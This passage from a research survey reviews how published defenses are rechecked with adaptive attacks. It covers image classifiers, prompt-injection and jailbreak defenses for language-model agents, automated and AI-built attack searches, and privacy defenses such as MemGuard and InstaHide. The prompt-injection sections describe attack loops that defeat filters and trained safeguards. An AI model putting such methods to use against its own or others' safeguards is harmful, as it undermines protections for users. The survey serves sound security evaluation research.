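where the average runs over the noise δ. The first term is high when noise changes the answer, and the second is high when the network is overconfident. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise. It lowered the first term but did nothing to stop the second from growing.

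Tramèr and colleagues needed a picture with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. They took a real photo from another class, recorded all its scores, and altered the cat photo until its scores matched. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the matching over random noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged adversarial pictures less often than clean ones.

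#### An ensemble that nobody had attacked for long enough

Breaking the diversity defense by Pang and colleagues required no such insight. They trained several networks together and rewarded differences in the probabilities the networks gave to wrong labels, hoping that an image that fooled one network would not fool the others. They reported 48.4% accuracy, but ran their main attacks for only ten steps.

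Tramèr and colleagues began with the defense designers' own attack code. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per picture from different starting points cut it to 7%. They then used a published attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back toward the original, which cut accuracy to 5%. Repeating this attack a few times on the pictures still classified correctly cut accuracy to zero.

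#### What was wrong with the designers' tests

Tramèr and colleagues write that nearly all thirteen teams had tried adaptive attacks, although their case studies describe three of the papers as having no explicit adaptive analysis. The mistakes the other teams made in their adaptive attacks are instructive because most look like reasonable choices.

Mixup blends each picture with other random pictures before classifying it. Its designers attacked it by producing several finished adversarial examples and averaging them, but averaging failed examples usually produces another failed one. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense by averaging the gradient at each step of the attack instead.

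Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each label. They tested this defense with an attack that raised the score of whichever wrong-label detector scored highest, but an attacker has to fool the detector for the label the classifier assigns. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defense to survive. When they attacked one label at a time, accuracy in the version with a separate classifier fell from 30% to 11%.

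The attack Hu and colleagues used combined four goals in a single loss, with little control over their balance. Its code also omitted the standard step of taking the sign of the gradient, so the attack barely changed the input when the network was confident.

Some of the published results should have raised doubts. The error-correcting-codes paper included a graph showing nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than guess. The reported accuracy was too high because a numerically unstable calculation spoiled the gradients used by the attack, yet the paper cited the graph as evidence that its defense did not mask gradients.

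Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and blamed the designers' method rather than a lack of tools. They sent their results to all thirteen teams before publication. Twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth never replied. Every team had also made its code available, so the risk of a faulty reconstruction is much lower than in the 2017 and 2018 studies.

Image attacks still work on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain projected gradient descent on public image models to make pictures that misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models.

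### Twelve defenses for language models

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's interests. Injections matter most for agents, which are models that can use tools to send messages or delete files.

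Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defenses against these attacks, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The twelve fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that an optimizer has tuned to block harmful requests.
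- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to screen text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

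The attackers used a loop similar to the one for images. A program proposes text, scores the defended system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. In the search version, one language model writes the revisions and another grades them, for up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model also trains on its successes.

The search attack targeted seven of the defenses on several underlying models, using AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks that comes with its own fixed attack. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and of the search attack on GPT-5 Mini.

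| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The top row shows why a fixed attack can be a misleading test. On GPT-5 Mini with no defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A defense that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly against the fixed attack.

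MetaSecAlign is itself a modified model, so it is not in the table. The fixed attack worked on it 5% of the time and the search attack 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of attempts against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect with no defense.

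PIGuard is the clearest case of a defense that the attackers weakened without breaking. It cut the search attack's success by about a third on both models in the table, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The GPT-5 Mini results are harder to interpret. Spotlighting appears to help on that model, although it does nothing on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and think a larger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures, but they did not test this.

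Nasr and colleagues tested a search attack against MELON on a Llama model. With full knowledge of the defense, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Designers of secret-knowledge defenses could object that an attacker is not supposed to know the secret, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense.

#### The human testers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%. The comparison favors the participants as a group, because hundreds of people each had their own attempts and the program had one run.

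The success rate per attempt was much lower. With extended reasoning on in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of attempts worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. With reasoning off, the figures were 5.8% and 0.0%. Contestants reportedly beat every challenge, so the 0.0% must be rounded, which implies fewer than one success in 2,000 attempts. A drop of that size could be useful to an operator who can detect and block repeated attempts.

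These rates are noisy, though. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make injection easier, so the people who attacked the two versions probably differed in skill or practice.

#### Weaker self-testing than in 2020

Nasr and colleagues judge that language-model defenses are tested worse than image defenses were a decade earlier. Designers usually run a fixed list of old attacks, or apply an optimizer from an earlier paper unchanged and with a small budget. The typical fault in 2020 was a poor adaptive attack, but by 2025 many designers of language-model defenses were not attempting one at all.

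This makes the 2025 results a looser recheck. A designer who reports success on a fixed benchmark isn't necessarily claiming that the defense stops attackers who have studied it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which retests several published jailbreak defenses with an attack fitted to each, describes its results as a harder test than the original ones, not a correction of them. The same could be said of the 2025 results for some of the twelve defenses. But a defense that works only against attackers who don't know about it is of little use once its design is public.

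### Later tests of the same defenses

Other groups have also found large gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks, though not always as large. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published prompt-injection defenses earlier in 2025, with success rates above 50%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites Schwinn and Geisler's independent break of Circuit Breakers, which reached 100% success on both released models after three changes to the attack that the defense's designers had used.

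The most direct follow-up is *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which tests seven of the twelve defenses on small open-weight models. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. The attackers could see the defended agent's behavior but not its internals. Success rates may be lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported because the attacks were weaker, or because small models are not capable enough to carry out the injected task. The lower rates don't show that the defenses are stronger than Nasr and colleagues found, because a weaker attack's failure doesn't undo a stronger attack's success against the same system.

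A stronger attack does not expose every testing error, either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, guardrail and judge the same and changed only a text that the guardrail could read during scoring. The guardrail had a statistically significant benefit in three of four conditions with one text and in none with another. An adaptive attack would not have revealed this error, because it lay in what the test gave the defense.

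### What a hand-picked set can show about a field

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses in their set, but they did not draw the set at random, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of published defenses can be broken. With a random sample, a perfect score would put that share above 75% with 95% confidence. Suppose 40 of a field's 100 published defenses are breakable. Attackers who draw 13 at random should break about five, but attackers who read the papers first and choose 13 that look weak could break all 13.

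Their rule of one defense per idea could have biased the result in either direction. Because each idea counts once no matter how many papers use it, the rule would understate the failure rate if many papers reused a bad idea and overstate it if many reused a good one. They did not choose only easy targets, since they included one defense they expected to hold.

They were testing a different claim, that peer review and an adaptive test by the designers are enough to trust a defense. A few counterexamples would refute that, and they found many, with different causes. In the 2018 recheck, by contrast, seven of nine defenses shared one flaw. Nicholas Carlini was an attacker in all three hand-picked sets, so the results show what unusually experienced attackers can do. A less practiced attacker might have given up on the dropout defense after the first attempt.

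The 2025 set also omits the kind of defense most likely to survive. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. Injected instructions then arrive too late to change which actions the agent takes, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues reasonably explain that such systems suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Still, if they had included these three and all had held, the attacks would have broken 12 of 15 defenses, or 80%.

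Two small studies from 2026 suggest that the omission matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, checking replies for secrets is easier than policing everything an agent might do.

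*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. This result is preliminary, comes from a sample of three, and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

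## Standard attack suites and public leaderboards

Tailoring an attack to each defense takes an expert's time, which limits how many defenses anyone can recheck. A standard attack suite instead runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, so one team can test dozens of models and compare the results. Because these attacks are static, they can miss weaknesses that a person reading the code would find. The best-known suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

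### The four attacks in AutoAttack

To use projected gradient descent, the tester has to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice of either makes a defense look stronger than it is. Much of the published accuracy of the ensemble defense that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came from testing it with a step size that was too small. AutoAttack includes two versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and check progress at set points, first after 22 of the 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image it has found.

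The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual choice, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network scores a photo of a cat 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for "frog", which gives "cat" a 95% probability. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answer for any picture, but it shrinks the combined probability of "dog" and "frog" to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer working at normal precision rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow.

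Croce and Hein designed the other loss to avoid this problem:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{best wrong}}}{s_{\text{highest}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photo, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong label at a time and tries nine of them.

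The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

AutoAttack counts an attack on an image as successful if any of its four component attacks succeeds. This matters because each component fails badly on some networks. One network by Pang and colleagues had 89% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0% against the attack with the new loss. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB never succeeded, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%. Croce and Hein kept the settings fixed across models and datasets, so testers have nothing to tune.

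### How far 49 published models fell

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They used the designers' own models when available and otherwise retrained them with the designers' code. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 scored below their published robust accuracy. Thirteen fell by more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those by more than 30.

| Drop from the published figure | Models | Example (published, then AutoAttack) |
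|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Qin: 52.81%, 52.84% |
| Under 1 point | 4 | Alayrac: 56.30%, 56.03% |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 | Mądry: 47.04%, 44.04% |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 | Atzmon, on MNIST: 97.35%, 90.85% |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 | Zhang and Wang: 60.6%, 36.64% |
| Over 30 points | 8 | Taghanaki: 64.25%, 0% |

The median drop is 3.9 points, but the mean is 10.6 because the 13 worst models account for more than three quarters of the total drop. Most designers had overstated their results a little, and a minority enormously. The one model that did not drop came from designers who had tested it with 180 random starts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

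Some of the small drops may be noise, because some papers reported accuracy on only part of the test set. An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But noise alone would have raised about as many scores as it lowered.

A yes-or-no tally would lose most of this. Attackers who tailor an attack usually stop once they have made their point, so the model's remaining accuracy depends partly on how long they worked. AutoAttack applies similar effort to every model, which makes the sizes of the drops comparable. A tally also depends heavily on the definition of failure. Counting any shortfall, 98% of these models failed, but only 12% (six of the 49) fell to about 1% accuracy or less.

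The size of a drop in accuracy under attack also doesn't show whether a defense collapsed. A network by Wang and Zhang lost 40 points but kept 27%, so the suite weakened it without breaking it. A network by Chan and colleagues lost 15 of its claimed 15.5 points, which left almost nothing.

The 12% is much lower than the two thirds that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Many of the 49 models are variants of adversarial training, the method behind both defenses that held in 2018. The sample also leaves out models whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Attacks outside AutoAttack might also have broken more of the 49 models.

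Croce and Hein tested randomized defenses separately, averaging the gradient over 20 runs. All nine accuracy results, from three papers, were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. One of the models was ME-Net with adversarial training. A tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3%, so a static suite can sometimes outperform an attack tailored to the defense.

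### RobustBench

Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that have generally nonzero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimization loop while classifying an image. Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. The maintainers can temporarily list an unshared model, but they mark it as unverified.

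Croce and colleagues argue that defenses outside these limits mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. The rules exclude at least four of the nine defenses from the 2018 recheck: thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, random resizing and Defense-GAN. The leaderboard is therefore a poor sample for estimating how often defenses fail, because many of the kinds that failed are ineligible.

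Progress among the models that can enter has been real but slow. All of these scores are for CIFAR-10 with each brightness value allowed to change by 8/255:

| Date | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| March 2020 (Croce and Hein's tests) | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| April 2026 | 73.71% |

The model that led RobustBench in April 2026 came from a 2024 paper and was trained with 300 million added synthetic images. It mislabels about 6% of ordinary test pictures and more than a quarter of attacked ones.

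### When a tailored attack goes lower

A static attack suite can give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy that is far too high. Xiao and colleagues claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for k-Winners Take All, a defense that makes the network's output jump as the picture changes. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one and got 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% with an attack built for the defense. Judged by the AutoAttack result alone, the defense would have seemed to give modest protection, when it gave almost none.

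This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Such a drop is one of the symptoms on the 2018 checklist. The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes results from outside attackers.

That column currently decides first place. MeanSparse, a 2024 defense, adds a filtering step inside a network that has already been through adversarial training. Applied to the leading model, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The gain disappeared under a tailored gradient attack that substitutes a smooth function for the new step, a technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without MeanSparse. The same happened on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar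 collection with 100 classes, where accuracy was 42.67% without MeanSparse, 44.78% with it under AutoAttack, and 42.25% with it under the tailored attack.

For other models the bound is tight. A mathematical proof guarantees that one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests keeps at least 93.32% accuracy under any attack within the chosen perturbation limit. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack within that limit can lower it by more than another 0.64 points. Without such a proof, a score under AutoAttack is weak evidence of how robust a defense with a new mechanism is. Croce and Hein recommend the suite only as a minimum test.

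### Searching for adaptive attacks automatically

Tramèr and colleagues stressed that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses they attacked. But they had used only known techniques, so a program might still be able to find the right combination for each defense.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that automatically searches for attacks suited to a given defense. It first tries removing layers of the defended network or replacing their gradients with smooth substitutes. Next it searches over attack methods, their settings and their loss functions. It tests 64 candidates on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of pictures and repeats until one attack remains. Then it looks for another attack that works on the pictures the first one missed,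 and it can combine up to three attacks this way.

They ran the program on 24 defended models, four of which were existing models with a second defense or a random rotation added. It beat AutoAttack by 3.0 to 50.8 points on ten of them and roughly matched it on the other 14. Each search took 40 minutes to 26 hours on one graphics card.

The largest gain came on a detector by Stutz and colleagues, which kept 78% accuracy under AutoAttack. The designers' own tailored attacks had cut that to 32%, and the program cut it to 27% when Yao and colleagues let it chain eight attacks. On two of the thirteen defenses from 2020, however, the program left accuracy at about 2% and 3%, where Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0.16% and zero by hand. The scores of five highly ranked RobustBench models, all trained with variants of adversarial training, moved by no more than 0.08 points. AutoAttack's figures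 are therefore more trustworthy for that kind of model than for defenses with a new mechanism.

Yao and colleagues concede that inventing a truly new attack still takes an expert, so their results contradict the 2020 claim only in part. A program can fit an attack to a defense by combining known techniques that people have supplied.

### Attacks built by AI systems

Carlini and Tramèr, who led the 2020 paper, later helped to test whether language models could do the expert's job of attacking defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues started from more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed them to 211 that described distinct defenses with public code. They got the code from 46 of these to run, which gave them 51 implementations, and added 24 defenses that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An AI agent received each defense's code and had to write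 a program that produced adversarial examples.

The best agent on real code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of the 51 implementations (22%). On the teaching exercises, it succeeded against 13 of 24, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 18. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. A full run took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor, apparently for all 75 defenses, which would be roughly 20 to 45 minutes each.

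Most of the failures had little to do with security. In 20 of the 51 cases, the agent could not get the defense running in a form it could attack. Sixteen implementations used an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, and no model succeeded against any of them. Excluding those 16, the success rate is 11 of 35, or 31%. The agents date from early 2025, so the result is best treated as a minimum for what current systems can do.

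The 22% also shouldn't be read as the share of defenses broken, because Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever accuracy fell below half its level on ordinary pictures. By that rule, an adversarially trained network by Shafahi and colleagues from the AutoAttack tests would count as beaten, since it scores 86% on ordinary pictures and 41% under attack, even though its designers had claimed only 46% under attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a success as a definitive break, because they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings.

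A newer study, *Claudini* (2026), suggests that AI agents can also help with the part Yao and colleagues had reserved for experts. Agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised algorithms for attacking language models with full access to their weights. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against a safety model released by OpenAI, the best one had an 80% success rate on held-out dangerous requests, compared with at most 50% for existing methods. Algorithms developed on unrelated models also worked against a version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues had beaten. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defense.

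Designers have begun to test their own defenses with automated adaptive attacks. For *APEX* (2026), a defense for AI agents that use tools, GPT-5.4 generated attacks tailored to each defense compared. A low success rate in such a test shows that one attacking model, with the methods and budget its operators chose, rarely broke the defense.

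## Privacy defenses and their rechecks

Privacy defenses are meant to stop attackers from learning about a model's training data, whereas the attackers discussed so far wanted to make a model misbehave.

### Membership inference and reconstruction

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the training data included it. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records to predict their reactions to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the record itself, such as a private photo, and researchers score the attack by how closely the copy matches the original.

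Membership inference works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. Stronger attacks also use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained some shadow models with the record in question and some without it, then computed

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{target's score} \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(\text{target's score} \mid \text{trained without the record})}$$

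Suppose the record is a photo of a truck that someone mislabeled "frog". Shadow models trained on the photo give "frog" a probability of about 95%, and those trained without it give about 2%. If the target model gives 90%, it was almost certainly trained on the photo. For an ordinary, correctly labeled truck, both groups might give 99%, and the attacker learns nothing. Unusual records are therefore much more exposed than typical ones.

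Researchers long scored membership inference attacks by average accuracy on an equal mix of members and nonmembers of the training set, where guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues compared two attacks that both score 50.05%. Only the first threatens anyone's privacy, because it identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. They also tested a simple attack that was 60% accurate overall but right only 48% of the time about the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members.

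Privacy researchers have recommended reporting the share of training-set members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of nonmembers. But this score is an average over the whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks to measure each picture separately. The attack identified 4% of members across the dataset, but the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time.

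### Adversarial regularization and MemGuard

Milad Nasr, who later led the 2025 attacks on language-model defenses, helped design one of the first dedicated defenses, in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018). During training, a second network, *I*, tries to tell members from nonmembers by looking at the classifier's output, *F(x)*. The classifier then minimizes

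$$\ell(F(x), y) + \lambda \log I(F(x), y)$$

The first term is the usual loss, and the second is high when *I* assigns a high probability to the record being a member. Raising λ puts more weight on lowering that probability.

*MemGuard* (2019), by Jia and colleagues, adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores without changing the classifier itself or which label scores highest. The noise turns the scores into an adversarial example against the attacker's own classifier, which can then no longer tell training-set members from nonmembers.

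Both teams used neural networks as attackers and reported attack accuracy close to 50%. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, March 2020) rechecked both defenses on records of purchases, hospital stays and visited places. Song and Mittal instead compared simple quantities, such as the model's confidence in the correct label, with a separate threshold for each class.

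| Defense | Data | Attack accuracy reported by designers | Attack accuracy in the recheck | Same attacks with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | Purchases | 51.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Adversarial regularization | Hospital stays | 51.0% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| MemGuard | Places | 50.1% | 69.1% | 78.1% |
| MemGuard | Hospital stays | 50.3% | 74.2% | 79.4% |

Adversarial regularization reduced leakage, but it also lowered the purchase model's accuracy on new records from 80.9% to 76.6%. When Song and Mittal instead stopped ordinary training early, at about the same accuracy as the defended model, the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time, so the defense was no better than training for less time.

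Arithmetic can refute MemGuard's figure for hospital stays. The model labeled 99.95% of its training records correctly but only 51.77% of other records. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the label is correct will correctly identify 99.95% of members and 48.23% of nonmembers, or 74.1% on average. MemGuard never changes the label, so it cannot affect this attack.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues built stronger attacks that also use only labels. They altered a record repeatedly and checked how often the model's label stayed the same, because a model's predictions tend to be more stable around its training records. On the purchase data, an attack that reads confidence scores was 86.1% accurate without MemGuard and 50.0% accurate with it. The label-only attack was 87.4% accurate in both cases. It used 10,000 queries per record, which would cost about $1 at the prices they cite. The attack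 had broken MemGuard by July 2020, ten months after the defense was published.

They named this kind of defense "confidence masking", after gradient masking. They also proposed treating it as a warning sign when an attack that uses the confidence scores does much worse than one that only checks whether the label is correct. The 2018 checklist includes a similar warning sign.

Jia and colleagues had tested MemGuard against six attacks, but Song and Mittal found that four were not adapted to the defense. The other two assumed an attacker who knew that MemGuard added noise but not how it generated the noise.

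These rechecks, however, mostly measured average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify members of the training set when very few false positives are allowed. MemGuard may therefore still hinder an attacker who needs to be sure that a particular person's data was included.

### InstaHide

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora presented at ICML in 2020, tries to disguise pictures so that other people can train a model on them without seeing them. In its strongest version, it blends two private pictures, *x*, with four public ones, *p*:

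$$e = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \lambda_4 p_2 + \lambda_5 p_3 + \lambda_6 p_4)$$

The random weights λ add up to 1, and σ randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. The scheme's designers argued that the work needed to break it grows as Nᵏ, where N is the number of public pictures and k is the number of pictures in each blend. With 10,000 public pictures and six per blend, that would be around 10²⁴ steps.

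In November 2020, Carlini, Deng and colleagues, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), published an attack that avoids this search:

1. They removed the signs. If a blended pixel is 0.3, the encoding contains either 0.3 or −0.3, and the absolute value is 0.3 in both cases.
2. They trained a neural network to recognize when two encodings share a private picture, which it did with 91% accuracy. InstaHide encodes each picture many times, so they could gather the encodings that belonged together.
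3. They read the weights of the private pictures from the published labels, which InstaHide blends in the same proportions.
4. They searched for the private pictures that best explained all the encodings, treating the public pictures as noise.

InstaHide's designers had released a public challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. The designers had not released the originals, so Carlini and colleagues checked their copies by separately breaking the random-number generator in InstaHide's code.

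Neither of the settings the designers had offered for extra security helped much. Blending in more public pictures makes the attack easier, because their sum behaves more like even noise. Releasing only one encoding of each picture stops the original attack, but a second attack, which requires access to the collection of public pictures, correctly identified all three public pictures in 69% of the four-picture blends tested. Subtracting those three leaves a close copy of the private picture.

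Carlini and colleagues also proved, under fairly broad assumptions, that if a model can learn accurate labels from encoded records, an attacker can tell which of two records an encoding came from. This rules out the strongest kind of privacy for any such scheme, but not protection against reconstruction. In December, after the attack was public, Nokia announced that InstaHide had taken second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

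### Data hidden in shared gradients

In federated learning, many devices train one model together and share gradients instead of their data. But a gradient depends on the data that produced it. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees the gradient adjusts a dummy picture until its gradient matches the one they saw.

In December 2021, Huang, Gupta and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some gradient inversion attacks relied on strong assumptions and that existing defenses could stop the best of them with little loss of data utility. All four of InstaHide's designers co-wrote the paper.

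Ten months later, *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported that a simple adaptive attack on image and text data broke existing defenses, including gradient compression, which had seemed especially effective. The attack uses a model trained on auxiliary data to reconstruct records from their gradients. The result does not cover an attacker who lacks suitable training data. Researchers continue to propose new defenses, for example in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

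### Five defenses rechecked in 2024

Aerni and colleagues tested five privacy defenses that had no mathematical guarantee. They left out several well-known ones that other researchers had already defeated, including MemGuard and adversarial regularization. The five were:

- **HAMP** trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order.
- **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
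- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from their answers, and for each record it uses only models that never trained on that record.
- **Data-free distillation** trains the final model entirely on synthetic pictures.
- **Self-supervised learning** learns most of what it needs from unlabeled pictures. Its inventors did not propose it as a privacy defense.

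Measuring every record separately takes thousands of training runs, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 test records, called canaries, that imitate the most exposed records in a real dataset. For most defenses, the canaries were mislabeled pictures. The researchers also adapted the attack to the defense when necessary. For example, they used only the model's predicted labels against HAMP.

Aerni and colleagues compared the five defenses with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise at every step. With enough noise, DP-SGD provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. They used so little noise that the guarantee became meaningless, and they judged DP-SGD only by how well it resisted attack. The table gives the share of members identified at a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

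| Defense | Standard attack, ordinary records | Adapted attack, canaries | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 89% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88% |
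| DP-SGD, less noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 4.8% | 63.2% | 92% |

By their account, the usual tests had understated leakage by a factor of between 2 and more than 50. Part of that gap comes from measuring records that are more exposed, since the same change raises the undefended model's score from 13.4% to 100%. Data-free distillation looked like the most private of the five defenses on ordinary records but was the second worst on canaries.

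At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked roughly a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five. DP-SGD lost this advantage at higher accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate than the least noisy version of DP-SGD and leaked less.

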